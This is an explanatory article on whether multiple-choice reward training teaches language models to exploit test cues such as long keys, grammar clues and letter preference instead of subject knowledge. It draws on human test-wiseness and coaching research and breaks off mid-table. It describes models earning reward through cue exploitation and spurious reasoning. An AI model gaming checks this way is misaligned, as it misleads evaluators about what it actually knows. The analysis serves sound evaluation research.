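# Do Verifiable Multiple-Choice Rewards Train Test-Wiseness Instead of Knowledge?

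## What does a multiple-choice reward measure, and what is test-wiseness?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Developers first used the method mainly for mathematics and code. Many now also use it for multiple-choice questions, because checking an answer takes little more than comparing two letters.

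*Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice* (Willing, 2013), a dissertation on test formats, traces multiple-choice testing to the First World War, when the US Army used its Alpha test to classify 1.5 million soldiers. By 1951 the psychologist Robert Thorndike was warning that "test-wiseness", a knack for taking tests, probably affects any test score. The same concern now applies to language models, since a model rewarded for choosing the correct letter on medical questions may be learning medicine, how to take medical exams, or some of each.

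### The parts of a question

Testing specialists call a single question an item. The part that poses the problem is the stem, and the possible answers are the options. One option, the key, scores as correct; the others are distractors. Here is an invented item:

> Why do doctors advise patients on the blood thinner warfarin not to start eating large amounts of spinach?
>
> A. Spinach contains caffeine.
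> B. Spinach is rich in vitamin K, which the liver uses to make the clotting factors that warfarin suppresses.
> C. Spinach dissolves the tablet.
> D. Spinach causes fever.

The key is B, and a pharmacist would give that answer without looking at the options. Someone who has never heard of warfarin can still get the mark, since a blind guess succeeds one time in four. A careful reader will do better, because B is much longer than the other options and is the only one that mentions clotting, which fits the words "blood thinner" in the stem. A cue is a feature like these that points to the answer without requiring the tested knowledge. A reader can also use elimination, which means reaching an answer by rejecting the other options. Someone who knows only that spinach contains no caffeine and causes no fever can rule out A and D, and then has an even chance of guessing correctly.

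That reader has what Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, calls partial knowledge, which is relevant to the subject but not enough to settle the answer. Yang uses Rogers and Bateson's model of skilled test-taking, in which the test-taker first searches memory for the answer, turns to cues if the search fails, and finally guesses among the remaining options. Rogers and Bateson interviewed 77 Canadian school-leavers who thought aloud while answering deliberately flawed items, and the students' behavior broadly fitted the model.

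A small experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the advantage. In *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates on Items of Varying Difficulty Levels*, Royal and Hedgpeth (2013) gave 63 real medical-school items to 14 office staff with no medical training and asked them after each item how they had chosen. Blind guesses were right about 24% of the time, and guesses that used a cue or some partial knowledge were right 45–49% of the time. The staff classified their own guesses, and they may have guessed blindly mostly on the harder items, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the strategy. Still, the warfarin item is fairly realistic. Willing cites a 1984 analysis of 1,220 items from US college exams, about 44% of which contained a cue that a test-wise student could use to rule out at least one distractor.

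### How the reward works

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, gives a general account of RLVR. Applied to a multiple-choice item, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model receives the stem and the options.
2. It writes several responses, each with some reasoning and a final letter. Chance plays a part in how a model writes, so the responses differ.
3. A program finds the letter in each response and compares it with the key.
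4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses that earned a reward become more likely and the others less likely.

The cycle then repeats with other items. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as r = 1 if the chosen option is the key and r = 0 otherwise. Real training code is barely more complicated. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on medical exam questions with a reward function a few lines long. A response in the wrong layout scored −1, a response with the correct letter scored 1, and anything else scored 0.

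*StructVRM* (2025), which describes a training system for models that handle images as well as text, applies the same exact-match rule to multiple-choice problems and calls its feedback "noiseless". That description fits the letter but not the reasoning, which isn't part of the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one variable for whether the reasoning is accurate and complete and another for whether the final answer is correct, and the reward equals the second. On the warfarin item, a response earns 1 whether it explains the role of vitamin K, picks B for being the longest option, or guesses B by luck.

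Guo and colleagues use the term spurious reward for a reward that follows a correct choice reached by faulty reasoning. They split the chance of earning a reward into two parts:

P(reward) = P(sound reasoning) × P(key, given sound reasoning) + P(flawed reasoning) × P(key, given flawed reasoning)

The second product is the spurious part, and it can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts and always picks the correct option when it does. In the other 60%, it guesses among four options and is right a quarter of the time, which adds 15 percentage points to the reward rate. The model earns a reward in 55% of attempts, and about 27% of those rewards are spurious. Now suppose the model learns to rule out two weak distractors before guessing, but still reasons soundly in only 40% of its attempts. Its guesses are now right half the time, so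 the reward rate rises to 70% and the spurious share to 43%.

This problem is much smaller in open-ended mathematics, because faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number by accident. It has already appeared in medicine. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes complex multiple-choice problems as often having "simple, guessable answers" and concludes that a right-or-wrong signal gives little information about comprehension.

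The reward can still favor sound reasoning, and the 2025 paper that separates reasoning from answers argues that RLVR implicitly encourages it. If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it receives more reward per attempt. The size of that advantage depends on the gap between the two success rates. In the example above, sound reasoning succeeded 100% of the time and flawed reasoning 25%, but the rate for flawed reasoning rose to 50% once the model could eliminate two distractors.

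### Test-wiseness and knowledge

In 1965, the measurement researchers Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave the standard definition of test-wiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Test-wiseness raises a score only when an item has a flaw and the test-taker is able to use it. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the flaw or the ability matters more. Some treat test-wiseness as a by-product of bad question-writing, which better items would remove, while others treat it as a lasting trait that people carry from test to test. Both views have a counterpart in AI, where developers can repair the items but training might also build the trait.

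Test-wiseness is a case of what psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. The "construct" is what a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of pharmacology, and construct-irrelevant variance means score differences caused by something else. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides it into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores unfairly, as when a science test uses prose that poor readers can't follow. Irrelevant easiness raises scores when clues in an item's format give the answer away, or when some test-takers already know the material, such as a reading-test passage they have read before.

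Messick called where to draw the line "a tricky and contentious issue". Elimination is hard to classify. Millman, Bishop and Ebel list it as a test-wise strategy, but rejecting an option as false requires some knowledge of the subject. Doctors also rule out diagnoses in practice, so a test of clinical reasoning might reasonably give credit for elimination. There is no similar reason to give credit for rejecting an option because it doesn't fit the grammar of the stem.

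Knowledge can't be defined as choosing the key because, as Willing points out, a choice shows only which option the respondent thinks most likely. By a stricter standard, a model knows why patients on warfarin should be careful with spinach if it can explain the reason from the stem alone, without seeing the options, and if it gives the same answer after someone rewords the stem and replaces the distractors. The first condition prevents the model from getting help from the options, and the second guards against luck and dependence on one particular wording.

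*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) applies the first condition by comparing models' scores with and without the options. To allow for guessing on four-option items, the paper multiplies the no-options score by 0.75 and adds 0.25, which is equivalent to giving the model a blind guess on every question it missed. A model that answers 60% of questions without options should reach 70% with them, and a higher score suggests that the options themselves are helping.

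The standard may be stricter than necessary. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, a 2022 study of human test-takers, concludes that people's fact knowledge does not change with the response format. If so, a person's multiple-choice score can be a decent guide to what they could have written without seeing the options. Because the study tested people, it leaves open whether the same holds for a language model after thousands of rounds of reward for correct letters.

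### Five causes of a higher score

Suppose a model scores 55% on a medical exam before RLVR and 70% afterwards. Test-wiseness or any of four other factors could explain the increase, alone or together.

| Cause | What the model has gained | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test-wiseness | Skill at using cues and weak distractors | Hiding the options, or writing distractors as long and plausible as the key |
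| Memorized items | The answers to particular questions | Asking new questions about the same facts |
| Letter preference | A habit of choosing a letter that is often the key | Shuffling the options |
| Answer format | Putting the letter where the program looks for it | Rescoring the old and new responses by hand |
| Better recall | Easier access to facts it already had | None of the above |

Memorized items help a language model in the way that a familiar reading passage helps a person in Messick's example. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which can include published test questions. Because of this concern, Guo and colleagues ran experiments on Qwen2, a Chinese open model, rather than its successor, Qwen2.5. Memorization can also make a stem-only test, in which the model sees no options, misleading, because a model that has seen the item before may repeat the answer.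 This is one reason the definition of knowledge requires the model to answer correctly when the question is reworded.

Models favor certain option letters regardless of what the options contain, according to research mentioned in *Gazal-R1*. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, treat this preference as distinct from ability and estimate it separately in a statistical analysis of 189 models and 31,554 items. A preference for B raises a score only if B is the correct answer more often than the other letters. On a test with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, it is more likely to lower the score.

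The answer format matters because the scoring program can only credit an answer it can find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a model may solve a mathematics problem and still lose the reward by writing the answer in an unexpected form. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar at the start of their medical training run. The model could already reason about the questions to some extent, but it ignored the required layout and had to learn it before it could receive any reward. An improvement at that stage, known as a format gain, is not evidence that the model has become better at medicine.

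Better recall is the hardest of the four to separate from learning the subject. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improves factual recall mainly by making facts already stored in the model easier to reach. An answer that the model used to produce only rarely becomes its usual one. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that, after training, two models of different sizes were better at recalling common facts that they had previously failed to produce and that were left out of the training. Such recall meets the two-part standard, so it counts as knowledge here, even though the model has not learned a new fact the way a student does from a textbook.

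### Why the distinction matters

Answers that a program can check are scarce outside mathematics and programming. Grading a written diagnosis or a legal argument takes an expert, or another model whose judgment may be wrong. But medicine, law and the sciences have many exam questions with official answer keys, and Zhang and colleagues present such questions as a source of "abundant verifiable labels" in many fields. Their training set contained 10,178 questions from professional medical board exams.

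Models trained with multiple-choice rewards are usually tested on multiple-choice questions too. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their model on 1,273 further questions from the same source and on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The second set checks whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar questions, but a model that had learned to exploit the options could use that skill on both sets, and its higher scores would look like improved medical ability. Doctors aren't given a list of possible answers when they see a patient, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the format leaves out much of medical work, such as writing reports and holding conversations.

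Developers disagree on whether to use multiple-choice questions in RLVR. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of the medical model AlphaMed applied RLVR directly to these questions and reported gains, while the developers of two general-purpose models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded such questions or rewrote them without options.

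## How can people answer test questions without knowing the subject?

Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who gave test-wiseness its standard definition in 1965, also outlined the skills it covers. One part of their outline lists skills that help on any test, and the other lists skills that exploit the habits of a particular test-writer. Nguyen (2003) reproduces the full outline in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*.

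### Skills for any test, and skills for one test-writer

Many of the general skills are ordinary good sense, such as working quickly, skipping hard items and coming back to them, reading the directions, and checking the answers. Another skill is knowing when to guess. Some exams deduct part of a mark for each wrong answer, usually a third of a mark on a four-option item, so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. A blind guesser gains 1 mark a quarter of the time and loses 1/3 of a mark the rest of the time. Ruling out one distractor raises the average gain to 1/9 of a mark per guess, and ruling out two raises it to 1/3. The outline therefore recommends guessing, even under a penalty, once elimination has improved the odds enough. The RLVR rewards described earlier deduct nothing for a wrong letter, so a model in training always does better to guess than to give no answer.

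The last general skill is deduction from the logic of the options. If a question has only one correct answer and two options mean the same thing, both must be wrong. If two options contradict each other, at most one can be right. Test-takers can also sometimes find the answer to one question stated in another.

The second part of the outline, on the test-writer, advises test-takers to answer at the level of sophistication the writer expects and to notice how the writer's correct answers differ from the distractors. Millman, Bishop and Ebel list many of these differences along with their opposites. A writer may make the correct answer longer or shorter than the distractors, and may put it among similar statements or apart from them. Such a cue helps only someone who knows, or correctly guesses, the writer's habit.

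Study guides tend to turn these habits into general rules. Bethel University's student handout *Test-Wiseness Clues* advises that the most general option is often correct. Willing, by contrast, built a test of test-wiseness in which some correct answers were less general than the wrong ones. Both patterns occur in real exams, so a student who always applies the handout's rule will sometimes lose marks.

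### The main cues

The best-known cue is a key that is longer or more carefully qualified than the distractors. *Examples of select item-writing flaws* (2016) includes a veterinary item about the most important consideration when giving ketamine to cats. Two of the distractors are unqualified statements of six and eight words. The key has 24 words and specifies how the vet gives the drug, for what purpose, and what happens when other anesthetics follow. Writers produce such keys because only the key has to be defensible. They also often add detail to distinguish the key from a distractor they worry is partly correct.

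Test-takers can also look for an option that repeats a word from the question. In the Bethel handout, "interest" is the correct answer to a question about what the Strong Vocational Interest Blank measures. Sometimes the correct answer matches the question in meaning instead, as in the handout's question about Charles Dickens's novel *Hard Times*, where the correct answer mentions the difficult life of a factory worker. These clues probably arise because test writers take the question and the correct answer from the same textbook sentence, then look elsewhere for the wrong ones.

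Grammar can give an answer away completely. Another Bethel item describes a type of biologist "known as an", followed by the options ecologist, structuralist, taxonomist and naturalist. Only "ecologist" begins with a vowel, so only it fits after "an". A writer who has the correct answer in mind will naturally word the stem to fit it, and may never reread the stem with each wrong option.

Absolute terms such as "always" and "never" usually mark a false statement, because a single exception refutes it. Bethel's example is the claim that operas are "invariably" sung in Italian. Test writers add such words to make sure a distractor is wrong, and put "usually" or "often" into the correct answer to protect it from objections. Moore, in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, points out that the cue can mislead less experienced test-takers, who may take an absolute statement at face value.

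Relations between the options can also narrow the choice. When two options are opposites, test-wise students often assume that one of them is the key. Bethel's example concerns the planarian, a flatworm, and offers both "an anterior brain" and "a posterior brain". Reversing the key is one of the easiest ways to write a distractor. A related habit is to change one part of the key at a time. Suppose the options for treating an infection are:

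> A. Penicillin by injection
> B. Penicillin by mouth
> C. Tetracycline by injection
> D. Erythromycin by inhalation

Penicillin appears twice and so does injection, and only A combines the two. Testing specialists call this a convergence cue.

Test-takers can also look for the option that least resembles the others. If an item asks what Frederick Banting helped to discover and offers a measles vaccine, a mumps vaccine, a polio vaccine and insulin, the correct answer is the only one that isn't a vaccine, because the writer thought of one kind of wrong answer and repeated it. Convergence instead favors the option that most resembles the others, so a test-taker who knows both cues still has to decide which one applies.

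Students can look for the correct answer among the middle values or the middle positions. When the options are numbers, writers like to place distractors on both sides of the correct answer. Bethel's item on how many teeth an adult has offers 7, 15, 32 and 54, and the extremes are easy to discard. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Lions, Monsalve and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier research reporting that writers also tend to put the correct answer in a middle position on the page. But when Lions and colleagues examined 8,800 five-option items from Chile's university entrance exams, they found that the most tempting distractor was most often option C. Distractors that fewer than 5% of students chose were most often option E. The researchers hypothesized that writers think of the most plausible wrong answers first and write them down in that order. If so, a student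 who guesses C because correct answers tend to be in the middle will often pick the strongest distractor, and one who crosses out E will often eliminate a weak one.

### How well people use cues

In 1964 Gibb built a test to measure the use of cues directly, and his study became the most often cited evidence that test-wiseness affects scores. Willing explains that the questions in such a test must be so hard that few people know the answers, and each must contain a cue. A score above chance then reflects skill at using cues.

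*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes a later version with two forms of 24 items each, four for each of six cues. The 39 entering medical students who took it averaged 64% on one form and 66% on the other. Some of them may have known some of the answers, but their scores were fairly consistent across the two forms (a correlation of 0.68), as one would expect of a real skill. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, gave seventh-graders deliberately faulty items and found from their comments that they too were quite proficient at using the clues. Their teachers seemed unaware of providing any clues in their own tests.

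In a stricter design, Willing wrote 24 cued items and a matching set without the cues, and randomly assigned 181 psychology students to different versions. Cues raised scores, and did so more when students saw all the options together than when they saw them one at a time. Willing then used a published ten-item German test that doctors take to keep their licenses. Eight of the items contained cues. People with no medical background could exploit these cues even without being told about them, but scored at chance on the other two items. Of the nearly 24,000 physicians who had taken the test, 83.3% got every item right. This proves little by itself, since the doctors knew medicine and had an article to study, but the test could hardly have identified those who hadn't read the article.

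Both of these tests put cues in most or all of their items. *Differential Length and Overlap with the Stem in Multiple-Choice Item Options* (Casu and García-García, 2019) tested how a single cue affects a normal item. The study started with 18 sound three-option items in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. In nine items, experts lengthened the key by at least five words that carried no information. In the other nine, they made the key share at least two more words with the stem than any distractor did. Each of the 55 students saw some items in their original form and others altered.

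The padded version was easier for six of the nine items, significantly so for three. The version with stem overlap was easier for seven, but significantly so for only one. The sample was big enough to reliably detect only large effects, so the experiment can't rule out moderate ones. Padding with empty words is also a weaker cue than most real long keys, because it adds length without the careful qualification that long keys usually contain.

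Pham, Besanko and colleagues ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (2018). They wrote 100 pairs of medical items, ten for each of ten flaws, with a sound and a flawed version in each pair. In a mock exam, 263 medical students each took one of two papers, which presented half the content in flawed form and the other half in sound form. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for six of the flaws.

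| Flaw | Flawed version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Key is the longest option | 66.2 | 61.9 |
| Clue from a term named after a person | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| Implausible distractors | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| Two options that look like a pair | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| Negatively phrased question | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| Main idea in the options, not the stem | 50.8 | 64.0 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for paired options, which Pham and colleagues had expected to help students. They predicted correctly for only four of the ten flaws and concluded that the effects of flaws are neither systematic nor predictable.

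The effects of the long key and the implausible distractors are also less certain than they look. Pham and colleagues made ten comparisons without adjusting for the number, and neither result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction. They divided the students by surname, which is not quite random assignment.

A small average gain can reflect a larger effect on the students who need the cue, because a cue adds nothing for someone who already knows the answer. About 62% of students answered the long-key items correctly without help from length. If the cue harmed nobody, the gain of 4.4 percentage points means that about one in nine of the students who would otherwise have missed the item got it right because of the cue. The same calculation for the named terms gives more than one in five.

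Researchers can also measure knowledge separately and see what test-wiseness adds. In a 1974 study that Nguyen describes, Rowley gave students vocabulary and mathematics questions in both multiple-choice and free-response form, and measured their test-wiseness. Among students with equal free-response scores, those who were more test-wise did better on multiple-choice vocabulary. The correlation was 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in scores. In mathematics it was close to zero. A plausible reason is that word associations can hint at the correct answer to a vocabulary question, while the options in a calculation are usually just numbers.

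Researchers have long disagreed about how much an effect of this size matters. Scruggs argued in 1985 that test-wiseness as a major source of error was a myth, and that his colleagues had confused statistical significance with practical importance. He was probably right about most students in Rowley's study. But an average across students does not show how much someone could gain by practicing only cues, which is closer to the situation of a model trained with reward.

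### Flawed items in real exams

Many real exams contain these cues. Medical schools do not routinely train their teachers to write questions, according to research cited in *The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2017). Three studies examined the flaws that result. In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (2005), Downing had three judges check four medical school exams against 31 item-writing principles. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* covers 46 exams from a veterinary course. Moore used an automated tool to check three sets of questions, including retired items from the US medical licensing exam, for 19 flaws.

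| Study and exam | Items | With any flaw | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing: medical school | 219 | 46% | Few; most flaws were unclear or negative stems |
| Veterinary school | 1,925 | 71% | Longest key in 20.6% of multiple-choice items, grammatical clues in 15.4% |
| Moore: US medical licensing | 653 | 35% | At least one cue in 29.9% |
| Moore: third-grade mathematics | 365 | 59% | At least one cue in 21.1% |
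| Moore: university computer science | 212 | 93% | At least one cue in 39.6% |

The totals aren't comparable, because the studies used different lists of flaws. Within Moore's data, the licensing exam had the smallest share of flawed items. Experienced experts wrote its questions under guidelines that warn against overlong keys. Even so, most of its flaws were cues, mainly words that appeared in both the stem and the key.

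Tests for practicing doctors are no better. Willing cites a review of 40 continuing-education items that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2003. The longest option was correct in half of them. A study of 200 items from four German journals found hidden cues in every training unit. Such cues can greatly help someone who is guessing. In the 1984 analysis of US college exams mentioned earlier, using the available cues almost tripled the chance of answering the flawed items correctly.

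Downing's paper is the usual source on how flawed questions affect pass rates. He scored the flawed and the sound items in each exam as if they were separate tests, each with its own pass mark. Of 749 exam results, 86% were passes on the sound items and 77% were passes on the flawed ones. In 102 cases a student passed the sound items and failed the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened. Downing concluded that perhaps 10–15% of the students tested had failed when they should have passed, purely because of badly written questions.

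That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Nearly all of the difference came from one exam, in which 151 of 177 students passed the sound items and only 89 passed the flawed ones. In another exam, slightly more students passed the flawed items. The two sets also covered different content, so the flawed items may have tested harder material. Each set had only 14 to 45 items, and with tests that short, some borderline students would pass one and fail the other even if every item were sound.

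Downing also estimated how far the two sets measured the same thing. If they measured exactly the same thing, students' scores on them would have a correlation of 1 after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. In the exam with the large gap, the corrected correlation was 0.77. The square of that number, about 59%, is the share of variation the two sets have in common. Downing attributed the remaining 41% to the flaws. Across the four exams, the share attributed to flaws ranged from 0 to 41%, with a median of 20%.

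These flaws mostly made questions harder. Two-thirds of the flawed items had an unfocused or negative stem, and Downing was surprised to find that students who were "presumably very testwise" did worse on them. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty, while a cue produces irrelevant easiness. Downing's results show that bad questions can distort an exam, but they are weak evidence about test-wiseness, though papers on the subject often cite them.

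Moore tried to separate the effects of cues and confusing wording. He predicted that cues would make questions quicker and easier to answer, and that confusing wording would make them slower and harder. Confusing wording increased response times by 14–29%, depending on the set of questions. Cues had no significant effect on speed, and no significant overall effect on difficulty in the two sets where he could test this.

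This is weak evidence against the idea that cues matter, because the design was not well suited to finding their effects. Moore compared different items, some with cues and some without, whereas Pham and colleagues compared two versions of the same item. He also used averages over everyone who answered, including the many who knew the answer and didn't need a cue. He notes that detecting a cue, as his tool does, is not the same as measuring its impact.

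Studies disagree about which students flawed questions hurt most. Boston University's *New study highlights the importance of careful multiple choice question construction* describes an experiment with 85 medical, dental and graduate students. The number of flaws in a question did not affect its overall difficulty, but questions with more flaws had a greater impact on low-performing students. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed tests hurt high achievers but not low achievers. Different mixes of flaws might explain the disagreement, since a cue helps people who don't know the answer, while a confusing stem can mislead people who do.

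### Answering with the passage withheld

Reading tests allow a more drastic check, which is to remove the passage that is supposed to supply the answers. If people can still answer the questions, something else must be helping them. In 1973 Tuinman tried this with five major reading tests and found that children could answer many of the questions without the text. In 1990 Katz and colleagues did the same with the reading section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. Students who had never seen the passages scored well above the 20% expected from blind guessing on its five-option questions. Katz and colleagues argued that the section was to a large extent measuring something other than reading comprehension.

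Freedle and Kostin replied that above-chance scores without the passage do not show that readers ignore it when they have it. Suppose students score 70% with the passage and 40% without it. It does not follow that more than half of the first score has nothing to do with reading, because a student who could have worked out an answer from general knowledge may well have found it in the text instead.

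Other research supports the view that readers do use the text. Casu and García-García summarize several studies by Freedle and Kostin and others on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Listening and reading items were easier when the correct option shared words with the relevant sentence of the text, and harder when a wrong option did. Readers who ignored the passage would not show that pattern. The pattern is only partly reassuring, though, because shared words are themselves a cue that readers can use without fully understanding the passage.

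The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Katz and colleagues showed that the items contained clues to their answers, which is a fault no matter how students normally approach them. Freedle and Kostin argued that the test's scores were evidence of reading ability under normal conditions. The same distinction matters for language models, some of which can answer benchmark questions from the options alone.

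It is possible to write questions that don't give away their answers. *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading German texts, includes four-option comprehension questions. Its developers gave these questions to people online who had not seen the texts. Both graduates and people with other backgrounds scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and significantly lower than people who had read the texts. By contrast, Willing cites research by Rost and Sparfeldt in which school pupils could often find the correct answer by comparing the options, without knowing the question.

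### Elimination and partial knowledge

Elimination is hard to classify because rejecting an option may require knowledge of the subject. Nguyen raises the same objection to another strategy in the outline, preferring an option that covers several statements the test-taker already knows are true.

One item that Pham and colleagues wrote shows how students can eliminate options both with and without medical knowledge. It asks for the best way to confirm that a breathing tube is in the windpipe and not in the passage to the stomach. In the flawed version, two of the five options are the concentrations of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. The correct answer is carbon dioxide. A student with no medical knowledge can reject the other three options because these two look like a pair. To choose between the two without guessing, the student has to know some physiology. Ordinary air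 contains plenty of oxygen, so finding some in the tube proves little, whereas a steady supply of carbon dioxide has to come from the lungs. A student who rejects oxygen for that reason has used nearly all the physiology that the item was meant to test.

Partial knowledge helps more when the distractors are weak. General knowledge may then be enough to eliminate everything but the correct answer, while a student facing strong distractors may need to understand the topic well to reject even one. In the veterinary study, 22.9% of the multiple-choice items had implausible distractors, the second most common flaw after awkward stems.

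Examiners sometimes give credit for elimination on purpose. The pass marks in Downing's four exams came from a modified version of the 1954 Nedelsky method. In the original method, judges decide which distractors in each item a barely competent student would recognize as wrong, then assume the student guesses among the remaining options. If such a student could reject three of the five options, the item adds half a mark to the pass mark. Judges using this method therefore treat partial knowledge as a normal part of minimal competence.

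## Does training people on tests teach them the subject?

Most of the people in the studies above used cues and elimination without being trained to. Schools and coaching companies also teach these skills and have students practice on old questions for weeks. This coaching is the closest human parallel to rewarding a model for choosing the correct letter, and researchers have been measuring its effects since the 1950s.

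### What preparation adds to a score

Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). In 1983, Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik combined 30 controlled studies of coaching for achievement tests and found an average effect of 0.25. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies and found 0.26. At that size, the average student who prepared would outscore about 60% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if preparation had no effect.

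Hao and colleagues sorted the courses behind this average by how closely they followed the test. Courses that taught the test's subject area without drilling on the test had an effect of 0.33, and courses that stuck to the test's exact content and format had almost the same effect, 0.32. Courses in general knowledge or skills had none (−0.04). The 1983 review had reported the opposite. Most of its programs were short and test-oriented, and their average effect was only 0.17, while training in broad cognitive skills had an effect of 0.66, though that figure came from a single study.

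Courses that taught test-taking skills, such as guessing, elimination and managing time, had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for courses that didn't. But this compares different studies, and the courses differed in other ways too. Of the 62 results for courses that taught these skills, at least 48 must have come from courses that also concentrated on the test's subject area, content or format, because only 14 results in the analysis came from broad courses. The larger effect may therefore be due to the test-taking skills or to the content taught alongside them.

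Hao and colleagues list four possible reasons why preparation works. Students may become familiar with the test, become more test-wise, learn the specific material it covers, or improve their general ability. The last is unlikely, since preparing for one test barely improved scores on others (an effect of 0.06), but only four studies checked this. One tested whether a course for IELTS, an English exam, also improved scores on an English placement test.

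A 1984 review of 40 studies, which Hao and colleagues summarize, found that taking a practice test raised later scores by 0.42 standard deviations if the real test was identical and by 0.23 if it was a different version. Much of the difference probably comes from remembering particular questions.

### Why weak comparisons find larger gains

Researchers have studied coaching for the SAT more than for any other test. Each of the SAT's two main sections, verbal and math, is scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of roughly 100 points. Coaching companies have advertised average gains of more than 100 points on the two sections combined. These figures include the improvement students would have made anyway over a year of school. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, an analysis of a national survey of US students, found that scores rose by about 60 points between the PSAT, a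 preliminary version of the exam, and the SAT itself.

A comparison group solves that problem, but students still choose whether to be coached. In the national survey, coached students came from wealthier families, did more homework and got more encouragement from their parents to prepare. With an adjustment only for earlier scores, coaching appeared to add 33 points in total. Also adjusting for family background and schoolwork reduced the estimate to 22 points, and adding motivation and other kinds of preparation reduced it to 21.

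A US Federal Trade Commission investigation of coaching companies in the 1970s shows how much these choices can matter. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, describes three analyses of the same company's students. The Commission's Boston office compared coached and uncoached students without adjusting for differences between them, and estimated that coaching added 55 points to verbal scores. Adjusting for background reduced the estimate to 30. A researcher at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, then found that the verbal scores of students who would soon be coached were already rising faster than other students'. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 17.

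The best-known national study, Powers and Rock's *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (1998), surveyed more than 4,000 people who took the exam in 1995–96. About 500 had attended a coaching program outside school, and the rest served as the comparison group. The coached students gained 8 more points than the others on the verbal section and 18 more on the math section, according to Briggs's *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference* (2002). Powers and Rock then used five statistical methods to correct for differences between the groups, and got combined effects of 22 to 34 points. The organization behind the SAT sponsored the study and ETS published it, so both had an interest in a small effect, but the independent analysis of the national survey produced a similar estimate.

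Studies of SAT coaching tend to find smaller effects when they include a comparison group. Briggs reviews a 1990 meta-analysis in which the average effect across all studies was 30 points per section. Among published studies with a comparison group, it was 19 points in math and 8 in verbal. In the few studies that assigned students to coaching at random, the median effects were 12 and 14 points. Not all of the difference is due to bias, since the randomized studies tested shorter courses, averaging 16 hours instead of 36. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one small randomized study that found a large effect on math scores, almost a third of the students dropped out. The uncoached group also took a retired version of the exam that didn't count, so they may not have tried as hard.

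Hao and colleagues found no sign that randomized studies produce smaller effects. The average effect was 0.36 in randomized studies and 0.15 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had already excluded studies that had no comparison group or whose groups were unequal at the start, the designs most likely to exaggerate effects. The measured effect of preparation may also depend on what the comparison group did. It was 0.30 compared with no preparation and 0.14 compared with some other kind of preparation, but this difference could also be due to chance.

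Additional coaching produces diminishing gains. *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT* estimated that raising average scores by much more than 20 to 30 points per section would take an amount of teaching that "rapidly approaches that of full-time schooling", at which point coaching would be hard to distinguish from an education. The link between hours and gains may be even weaker than this estimate suggests. When Briggs added newer studies and removed those without a comparison group, the correlation fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 for verbal scores and 0.4 for math.

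### When scores rise on only one test

None of these figures shows what the students learned. A coaching course typically mixes content review, practice questions and tactics, and a rise of 20 points could come from any of them. Giving the same students a second test of the same subject can help show whether they learned it, because students who know more of the subject should do better on both tests. Score inflation is a rise in scores on one test that exceeds any improvement in the subject the test is supposed to measure.

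In the classic case, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published each school's results and pressed schools to improve them. The district used one ordinary commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

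The scores below are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in the spring, when the district held its tests, and each 0.1 is about one month of school.

| Year | Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first official use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
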